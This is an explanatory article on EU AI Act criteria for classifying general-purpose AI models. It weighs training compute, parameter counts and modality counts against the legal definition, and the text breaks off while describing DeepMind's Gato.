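# Criteria for deciding whether an AI model is general-purpose: modalities, task range and training compute

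## What "general-purpose" means in law and why it needs a test

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that performs many different kinds of task competently and that developers can build into many different products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market has duties that the maker of a narrower model does not, so someone must decide which models belong in the category. The developer decides first, but the AI Office, the arm of the European Commission that enforces this part of the Act, can later disagree.

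The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two models that each produce text and take 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Developers train the first on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources, as they do for the models behind chatbots. They train the second only to transcribe speech. The Commission counts the first as likely general-purpose and excludes the second, provided that transcription is all it does well. Since the models match in training computation and type of output, the classification depends on the range of things each can do. The AI Act names that property but doesn't give a way to measure it.

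### The basic terms

A model is the trained mathematical object that turns an input, such as a question or a recording, into an output. The Act does not define "model", as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It does define an AI system, roughly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model becomes a system once developers add other components, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot app is a system that contains a language model.

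That distinction is less clear in testing. Burden and colleagues call a language model without an interface an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions. A web search tool or a calculator lets a model do tasks that it could not do alone. Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers decide which of these components a model should have when it is assessed.

Training a model means setting its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years to perform 10^24, so developers run many chips at once.

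A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video. The transcription model takes in audio and produces text. In self-supervised training, developers hide part of the data, often the next word of a text, and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the missing part well. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, which makes very large training sets practical.

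### The definition in Article 3(63)

The legal definition is point 63 of *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act website. Its parts, in order, are these:

- It applies to "an AI model". The Act has separate rules for the systems that developers build around one.
- It mentions models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". The word "including" comes before this phrase, so self-supervision is an example and not a condition.
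- The model must display "significant generality".
- It must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". "Capable" directs attention to what the model can do, whatever its customers happen to use it for, and "competently" sets a floor on quality.
- The way the model reaches the market makes no difference. A free download and a paid online service get the same treatment.
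- Developers must be able to integrate it into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", meaning products that they or other companies build on top of it.
- Models that serve only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition.

Most of these parts will seldom decide a case. Burden and colleagues condense the definition to four requirements and focus on two, generality and the wide range of tasks, assuming for simplicity that a model that meets both is general-purpose. They note that this assumption could fail if a developer used cryptography to lock a broadly capable model into a single device, such as a robot, so that other companies could not build on it.

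Three recitals help with interpretation. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide the reading of the articles but create no duties. Under Recital 97, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", especially its generality and its capability across many tasks. The legislators thus tied the category to what a model does, and listed self-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning only as typical training methods.

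Recital 97 also specifies that the duties start once the model is on the market, which includes when a company builds its own model into its own product. A company that uses its model only for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover the most advanced models.

Recital 98 treats a billion parameters, together with large-scale self-supervised training, as a sign of generality. *Recital 99*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, gives large generative models as the typical example because they generate content flexibly and can therefore serve many tasks. Both models in the opening pair produce text, but the first can write a contract or a poem on request, while the second can only write what is in the recording.

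The Act still leaves "significant generality", "distinct tasks" and "wide range" undefined. If transcribing a lecture in Polish and transcribing a phone call in Greek are different tasks, a transcription model that handles fifty languages performs at least fifty tasks and begins to look general. Burden and colleagues observe that the breadth of a task and the number of tasks required depend on each other, so a regulator can reach the same result by requiring a few broad abilities or many narrow problem types. A number of tasks therefore means little until someone defines how broad a task is. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that the definition gives developers no specific criteria to check, and considers a precise list of the required capabilities and tasks unfeasible.

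Earlier drafts had the same weakness, but worse. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) examines the version that EU member states agreed on in 2022. That version covered any system whose provider intended it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, so the transcription model would plausibly have counted. Uuk and colleagues thought the wording might even cover linear regression, a basic method of fitting a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups judged their own systems to be general-purpose and another 13% could not tell. Those figures relate to the draft. The final text is narrower because it replaced the provider's intention with the model's actual generality, but it does not explain how to determine whether a model is general enough to qualify.

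### Whether a model is general-purpose, and whether it poses systemic risk

The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". People easily confuse being general-purpose with having systemic risk, partly because the Commission uses training compute as evidence of both.

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, whether a model is general-purpose depends on its breadth, not on how it compares with other models, so a model that is years behind the best can still qualify. The Act ties the systemic-risk tier to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models using the criteria in Annex XIII.

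The 10^25 presumption applies only to models already classified as general-purpose, so that classification has to come first. A model that could only transcribe speech would stay out of the tier even if a company used 10^26 FLOP to train it, because it isn't general-purpose. The text model from the opening example is general-purpose, but its training used a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption.

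A provider's duties depend on how its model is classified. Providers of all general-purpose models must document the model for the companies that build on it and, on request, for the authorities. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Providers of models in that tier must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

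### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to take measures against risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

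The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news outlet Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

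A company has some room to dispute the Commission's view of its model, because the guidelines do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, amended the EU's AI Act but did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3, point 63. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It revises the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds definitions of two sizes of smaller company. It does not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the rules for the systemic-risk tier and the duties of providers. The postponements to December 2027 and August 2028 concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends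 on how people use a system.

One amendment, the new Article 75, makes the classification more important. It gives the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and certain regulated products. A model's classification can therefore determine whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the products its developer builds on it.

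### Five yardsticks for a criterion

The Act provides no test, so regulators and researchers have proposed several. Judging these tests requires a standard. Uuk and colleagues say any criterion should be practical, flexible and future-proof. Burden and colleagues say it should fit the legal definition, be easy to apply, be hard to circumvent and remain relevant for about two years. Combining these overlapping lists and adding one point about timing gives five questions.

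1. Does the criterion track generality? This is the fit with Article 3(63) that Burden and colleagues require. Uuk and colleagues add that a criterion should work across fields, including language, vision, speech and robotics. Training compute fails on the opening pair of models, though a single pair does not show how well it does across models at large.

2. Can developers measure it? Both groups want a determination that is straightforward and objective. The Commission has the same concern, because many companies, some of them small, must classify their own models.

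3. How early do they know the answer? Neither group lists this as a requirement. It comes from an objection that Uuk and colleagues raise to one candidate, emergent abilities, which appear only as models grow: nobody can always identify in advance the systems that will develop them. The law makes timing matter, since the basic duties start when a model reaches the market. For the systemic-risk tier the clock starts sooner. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a published answer to a common question, makes clear that companies must notify the Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

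4. How easily can a developer game it? Uuk and colleagues warn that a company could deliberately fall short of a threshold, whether for the number of tasks or for scores on a standard test, and so avoid scrutiny.

5. How long will it last? The two-year horizon that Burden and colleagues chose in 2025 runs out in 2027. Uuk and colleagues would like a method that anticipates advances and can also react to leaps that nobody foresaw. The Commission, for its part, expects that it may have to change its own approach as the technology and the market develop.

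## Training compute and parameter count as signs of generality

The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but uses it anyway. Its indicative criterion, a rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model, is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A developer can check the compute part with simple arithmetic.

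### Estimating compute from parameters and data

For most language models, this formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the computer uses two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

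A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP. To reach 10^23 FLOP, it would need 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) tokens, or about 17 trillion. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 trillion.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them per token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting only the active ones gives 1.8 × 10^23, which is much closer to the number of operations the chips perform.

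Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 percent. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk tier, it uses a wider count that includes generating private synthetic data.

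### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

Recital 98 mentions both a billion parameters and "a large amount of data", but it gives a number only for the parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the Commission could replace the two thresholds with one. It chose 10^23 FLOP as the amount of compute developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

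The formula then implies that "a large amount" means about 17 trillion tokens. The billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens falls short of the threshold by a factor of 17, although a trillion tokens is a large amount of data by ordinary standards.

The Commission supports its figure with eight widely used models, which it does not name:

| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Estimated FLOP |
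|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
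| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Two of these models meet one threshold but not the other. Model A has almost four times the parameter count given in Recital 98, but its training compute is below the threshold, and would still be below it if the true figure were 30 percent higher. Model C has too few parameters to meet the recital's figure but meets the compute threshold because its developer trained it on 60,000 tokens per parameter. Model H, with exactly a billion parameters, was trained with about a hundred times as much compute as the billion-parameter model in the worked example. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of how much training a model has had.

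The list is decent evidence of what developers of small commercial models did in 2025. It is not evidence about generality, because it gives sizes, data and chip time but no task results. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its consultation, when its examples included several models below 10^23. It then dropped those models because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research, and raised the threshold to 10^23. This may be a sensible way to decide whom the Act should cover, but nobody had shown that models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP are narrow.

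Parameter count has further problems. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared possible metrics for regulating general-purpose models. They note that a mixture-of-experts design can greatly change the parameter count without making the model more capable, and that a developer can prune parameters after training without making the model much less capable. In their provisional ranking, compute correlates better with risk than parameter count does and is harder to circumvent. On this comparison, the Commission was right to prefer compute.

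### What the case for compute supports

The fullest defences of compute thresholds come from Heim and Koessler and from Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Each lists six advantages, which largely overlap: compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, it is hard to circumvent, and it tracks cost. Both groups wanted to identify models that might be dangerous, and only some of their arguments also apply to identifying general ones.

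The most important argument for using training compute is that it correlates with risk. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because people rely on them more. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three links is exact and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

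Heim and Koessler ask which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny, so they assume someone has already identified the general-purpose ones. Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend compute as a first filter for large, general-purpose models. Neither group tries to show that compute separates general models from narrow ones.

Training compute can still be a sign of generality if the training data are broad. A model's loss is an average over its data, so a model trained on contracts, recipes, chemistry and computer code cannot lower its loss very far without improving at many of them. The same compute spent on chess games would make a model better at chess. The Commission relies on something like this premise when it treats training on a broad range of text as a further sign of generality, but it did not include the breadth of the data in the criterion.

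There is some evidence that more training compute makes models more broadly capable when the data are broad. Pistillo and colleagues point to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which scores rise with compute and the amount of data. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and prominent critic of compute thresholds, reports in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that making a model much larger helps most with rare and underrepresented features of the data. She presents this as inefficient, because so much computation goes into learning so small a part of the data, but competence at uncommon things is a large part of what makes a model general. She also notes that multilingual models tend to need more compute for every language they add.

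Individual abilities improve much less regularly with compute than loss does. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and Pistillo and colleagues report that performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Hooker objects that scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Performance at writing code has improved fairly steadily with compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. This irregularity matters more for judging generality than for most purposes, because a general model has many abilities and a forecast of its loss does not show how many it will have. Pistillo and colleagues accept that capabilities are harder to predict than loss, but think compute still gives a reasonable estimate of what a model can do before later enhancements.

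The practical arguments for using training compute apply equally to judging generality. Developers have to budget for chips, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start training, but they can't test what it can do until it exists. Cloud providers bill by chip-hour and could confirm the compute figure without seeing the model or its data. These advantages help a company that must classify its own product, but they are not evidence that compute is related to generality.

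The cost argument for compute thresholds mostly fails at the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Defenders argue that a high threshold spares start-ups and universities because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million and 10^25 costs $7 million, counting only the final training run and making optimistic assumptions about chip rental. At the same rate, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which many small companies can afford. Pistillo and colleagues considered thresholds well below the most advanced models and thought them unwarranted, because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks. Their reasoning supports setting the threshold for dangerous models far above a sensible threshold for general-purpose ones.

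The argument about circumvention is also weaker near 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute without changing methods gets a less capable model. This strongly deters a company competing to build the best model in the world, but only weakly deters one training a model near the threshold. If the developer of the Commission's Model C had stopped at 27 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, the total would have been 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. The model would probably have been slightly worse at many tasks, but there is no reason to expect that it could have done noticeably fewer of them.

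### Compute spent on a narrow task

Hooker published the critique in July 2024, a year before the Commission's guidelines. It criticized the risk thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Most of the critique also applies to using compute as a sign of generality.

Hooker's basic objection is that FLOP measure the operations applied to the data, not the result. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training. They can differ just as much in breadth. Besides speech transcription, the Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games, simulate weather, sharpen images or fill in damaged pictures. That is ten times the threshold, but the Commission would not count such a model as general-purpose if it does nothing else well. CERRE (2025),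 a Brussels think tank on regulation, makes the related complaint that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral approach on which lawmakers originally built the Act.

Defenders reply that compute should only be a first filter. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, and then to base requirements on what they find. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, adds that the alternative would be to test every new model, which would hurt start-ups and mostly waste effort. The Commission has adopted a version of this approach, treating models above the compute threshold as general-purpose unless they turn out, exceptionally, to be narrow, and including models below it that turn out to be general.

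When compute is used as a filter, the error of including a narrow model is more likely to be corrected than the error of missing a general one. The maker of a large chess model has an incentive to tell the AI Office that the model only plays chess. The maker of a general model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP gains nothing by volunteering for extra duties, and the office may never examine the model. A filter also needs a second stage that judges breadth directly, and the difficulty of doing that led the Commission to use compute in the first place.

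Narrow models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold have probably been a minor problem so far, partly because developers spent their largest budgets on language. Hooker compared notable models from 2010 to 2024 and found that those with exceptionally high compute were mostly language models, while models for vision, biology and image generation typically needed far less. That could change as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. Each doubling makes it less expensive to use 10^23 FLOP on a single task.

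### Better methods and distillation

The opposite error, in which a general model falls below the threshold, is more worrying because training methods keep improving. Hooker collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. Over two years, the average of the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent. Some small models also beat far larger ones, as when Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits cleaner data, better architectures, and techniques such as training models to follow instructions.

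These results are from 2024, and most of them compare parameter counts rather than compute. In the Commission's list, Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but used 1.7 times as much compute. A small model that beats a large one may have trained on much more data. Hooker's examples are therefore stronger evidence against Recital 98's threshold of a billion parameters than against a threshold in FLOP.

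Efficiency gains at equal compute are also well documented, however. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train in July 2025, when the Commission published its guidelines, could be matched with about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP in December 2026 and about 6 × 10^21 by July 2028. The last figure is the amount in the worked example of a billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The estimate is a few years old and concerns performance, not range of tasks, so the dates are only illustrative, but there is much less doubt that the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling.

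Training compute also understates the effect of improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, usually adds only around 1 percent to a model's compute. Yet fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in the original compute would. Some enhancements, such as giving a model a search tool or more time to reason about a question, add little or nothing to training compute.

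Heim and Koessler answer first that algorithmic progress is gradual and affects the whole field, unlike a trick that one company uses to escape a rule, so regulators can adjust the threshold as it happens. Their second answer is that enhancements are unlikely to let a model catch up with rivals whose developers used orders of magnitude more compute. This second answer is a good one if the aim is to find the most advanced models, because that depends on how a model compares with others. It does not help with generality, because a small model can stay far behind the leaders and still learn to summarise, translate, write code and answer questions competently.

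Distillation can give a small model many of a larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce answers or other text, then trains a small "student" on that output. A student with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of such text uses 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the Commission's 10^23 threshold, even if the teacher took 10^25. The Commission expressly says that developers need not count the compute used to train the teacher. For the 10^23 threshold, its definition also appears to exclude the compute used to generate the text, because generating it does not update the student's parameters.

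Including the teacher's compute would not solve the problem. A company might use the same teacher to train a student that only sorts customer emails, and the student's compute total would be enormous even though it performs one task. The total does not show what a distilled model has learned or how much of the teacher's breadth it has kept. For these models, the Commission has to rely on the exception in its criterion, under which a model below the compute threshold counts as general-purpose if it is in fact general.

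### Fixed lines and moving targets

Hooker's last main objection is to using a fixed threshold at all. Fixed thresholds suit stable relationships, such as the one between birth weight and a baby's need for extra care, but the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly. Hooker therefore proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators might examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on several measures including compute.

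Forecasts suggest that fixed compute thresholds will capture more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects total spending on computation and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, compared with about 30 in April 2025. By contrast, the number of new models each year with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest model's is expected to stay steady, at a median of 14 to 16.

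The counts at 10^23 FLOP are larger and less certain. The database that Kumar and Manning used lists 2 models above that threshold for 2020 and 54 for 2023. Pistillo and colleagues later put the total at over 200. The database undercounts small models because it includes only notable ones, such as those with more than a thousand citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. A model that cost $70,000 to train would have to meet a criterion other than cost.

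A moving threshold would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but it cannot define generality, because the AI Act does not judge a model's generality by comparing it with other models. If regulators set the threshold as a percentile, a model that performs a hundred different tasks could lose its general-purpose status because competitors had released larger models.

The usual reasons for raising a compute threshold do not apply to one meant to identify general-purpose models, because none of them makes a model narrower. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might raise their thresholds if models prove less dangerous than feared, if society gets better at coping with them, or if cheaper computation brings too many small developers into scope. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers reach a given breadth with less compute. If the Commission lowered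 it, however, it would miss fewer general-purpose models but wrongly include more narrow ones.

The Commission's scientific advisers have become more cautious about such uses. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote. They still call compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before release, but find that its link with capability has weakened because developers now get more from synthetic data and from letting models reason for longer when they answer. They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a specific level of capability over time. The study is mainly about the 10^25 threshold, but its advice also raises a problem for the 10^23 threshold, because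 being general enough to count as general-purpose is much more like reaching a specific level of capability than ranking among the top 20 models.

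## The number of input and output modalities

The number of modalities a model handles seems closer to what the AI Act means by generality than training compute does, because it is a feature of the finished model rather than of how the developer made it. Some researchers already link modalities to generality. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024), a review of the field, notes that work on multimodal models concentrates on text and images, and applies the label "generalist" to models that also handle other kinds of data. A regulator could count a model's modalities and treat a high count as a sign that the model is general-purpose.

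### What counts as one modality

Counting a model's input modalities (what it accepts) and output modalities (what it produces) requires a rule for when two pieces of data belong to the same modality. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) shows that the usual rules give odd results. If modalities follow the human senses, a photograph and a printed page share a modality because people see both, while infrared images, which people can't see, belong to no modality. If modalities follow the way a computer encodes information, the same picture saved as a PNG and as a JPEG counts as two modalities.

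Parcalabescu and colleagues propose a rule that depends on the task. Two inputs belong to different modalities if the learning system receives them in different representations, or if the basic units of information in them cannot be matched one to one. Only what reaches the learning system counts, so if other software first turns speech into text, the input is text. Likewise, if the system produces text that other software turns into speech, the output is text. A screenshot of a sentence and a text file containing it are different modalities, because a machine has to process them very differently to recover the words. The rule works well for a researcher with one task in mind but less well for a regulator, because a general-purpose model has no fixed task and its number of modalities could change from one use to the next.

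The total also depends on how finely someone divides the data. *4M-21* (Bachmann, Kar and colleagues, 2024) presents a vision model with 21 modalities, up from 7 in its predecessor. These include photographs, depth maps, outlines, colour palettes, measures such as brightness, and the internal features of other vision models. Software derived most of them from the photographs. Burden and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of five modalities: text, images, audio, tables and sensorimotor data (signals to and from a body such as a robot arm). On that list, most of the 21 modalities would count as text or images.

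### Counting models and counting systems

People use "multimodal" for at least three different designs. Suppose a company wants an app that answers typed questions about a photograph. It could build the app in any of these ways:

- It trains one network on text and images together.
- It takes an existing language model and attaches an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into numbers the language model can process. *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces* (2022) describes early examples in which the language model's own parameters stayed fixed.
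- It chains two separate models. The first writes a caption for the photograph, and a text-only language model reads the caption and answers the question.

All three apps take in text and images and produce text, but the models inside them differ. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. It treats several trained parts as one model if they produce a single result together and cannot produce it separately. By this rule, the jointly trained network and the language model with its encoder are each one model with two input modalities. The chain contains two models, because the captioner and the language model each do a complete job alone. Its language model has only one input modality.

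The AI Act's category covers models, so a regulator counting modalities would score the language model in the chain lower than its rivals, although customers get much the same product. Companies also blur the boundary of the model itself. Sun and colleagues observe that providers often bundle a model with safety filters and standing instructions and call the whole package a model. They support a proposal that providers document exactly where their model ends. That would make counts easier to check, but a provider could still choose the boundary that gives the count it prefers.

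The same confusion can affect research results. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 through an interface in which a language model first rewrites the user's instructions. They treated the two models as a single black box and acknowledged that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For three important tasks, including mazes, they checked that a language model could not reliably find the answer from the image alone.

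### From more kinds of data to more generality

The case for counting modalities is that more kinds of data allow more kinds of task, and that more kinds of task make a model more general. If both premises are true, a high number of modalities indicates generality.

The first premise is true in a weak sense, since a model without image input cannot describe a photograph. But a model that accepts a kind of data may do very little with it. For example, a security model might use three input modalities (video, audio and radar) for the single task of detecting intruders, whereas a language model that handles only text can translate, summarise, write code and solve mathematical problems.

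Developers often add a modality to improve performance on a task the model already does. In *TerraMind*, Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding modalities on a single task, mapping lakes and rivers. One design scored 61.0 with satellite radar alone, 72.7 with ordinary satellite images alone, and 73.8 with both. Adding land-use maps as a third source improved the result again.

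TerraMind, which IBM and the European Space Agency built with other research centres, handles seven kinds of data, including text, and can generate any of them from the others. It performs several tasks, but all concern the Earth's surface. Training the larger version took ten days on 32 chips. Even at the chips' peak speed of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, so the model would look narrow by its compute despite looking general by its modalities. Protein models that combine sequences with three-dimensional structures are also multimodal but confined to a single field.

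The second premise is close to true by definition if the tasks are distinct and the model performs them competently, but a count of modalities guarantees neither. Burden and colleagues point out that a test of common-sense reasoning can be written or spoken, so a model that passes both versions has used two modalities to show one ability. Bachmann and colleagues use "modalities" and "tasks" interchangeably, because their model can predict any of its kinds of data from the others. That makes the first premise true automatically but weakens the second. Predicting the depth, outlines and main colours of a photograph counts as three tasks, although all three describe the same scene.

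Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, also doubt that higher scores across tasks simply mean a stronger generalist. They tested more than 100 multimodal models on over 700 tasks. They prefer to measure what they call synergy, which is how consistent a model's abilities are across modalities, and between understanding data and generating it. A model could have many modalities and do badly on this measure.

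Text-to-image models are a harder case because they have two modalities but one main function, generating images from text descriptions. A text-only language model has one modality, or ties at two if inputs and outputs count separately, so it does not rank higher under either method.

However, recent results suggest that "one main function" can understate what video generators do. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, giving it an image and an instruction for each. Its developers had trained it for almost none of these tasks, but it could outline objects, remove backgrounds and move a dot through a maze. With ten attempts per maze, it solved 78 percent of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Both versions took in text and an image and produced video in these tests, so the number of modalities cannot explain the improvement.

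Wiedemer and colleagues set a generous standard for the 62 tasks, taking even one success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model had the ability. Specialised models still did better at standard tasks such as finding edges, where Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best specialist 0.90. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports a more cautious test of Veo 3 on 12 categories of reasoning, with six videos for each prompt. It found "some potential", but the graders had to relax their standards for tasks that required a still camera, because most video models could not reliably produce one. By 2025, a video generator could attempt far more tasks than its label implied, but it was unreliable at many of them.

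### Why output may matter more than input

Burden and colleagues give modality a smaller role. They judge whether a model is general-purpose by its cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and use its modalities to decide what form the tests should take. A text model gets written questions and an audio model gets spoken ones. One could feed an audio file to a text-only model as a string of ones and zeros, but its failure would not be evidence about its reasoning, because nobody built it to interpret such strings.

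Burden and colleagues consider competence in one modality enough to show that a multimodal model has the ability being tested, so a text-only model is at no disadvantage. They make an exception for very constrained outputs. A model that can output only a single bit can hardly demonstrate logical reasoning except by choosing between two options. Under this approach, a model's modalities can only be used to rule out generality.

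The exception concerns outputs because they limit what a model can do in response to a situation, while inputs affect how much information it has about that situation. If the security company adds ten more sensors, its model can still only raise the alarm or not. A language model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can produce about 10^450 different sequences. Most are nonsense, but some are contracts, recipes or computer programs.

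The European Commission's indicative criterion also focuses on outputs, so a model that generates language can meet it whatever its input. The Commission's *General FAQ* justifies the choice of modalities on the same grounds as Recital 99, that flexible content generation can serve many tasks.

A general model needs both an output that can express many kinds of answer and an input through which people can specify many kinds of task. A model that sharpens photographs produces millions of pixels, and a transcription model produces text, but users cannot ask either for anything else. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that a facial recognition system is useful only when it receives an image of a face, and that its training limits which other objects it can recognise. Written instructions are a very good way to specify tasks, but a count of modalities gives them no more weight than radar.

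### Gato and its successors

Gato, a model DeepMind built in 2022, would score highly on almost any count of modalities. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, patches of images, button presses and the positions of a robot's joints into tokens in a single sequence, and trained Gato to predict the tokens that represented text or actions. To play a game, Gato received an image of the screen, predicted a button press, then received the next image and predicted again. It did not generate images, so on the five-entry list from Burden and colleagues it had three input modalities (text, images and sensorimotor data) and two output modalities (text and sensorimotor data).

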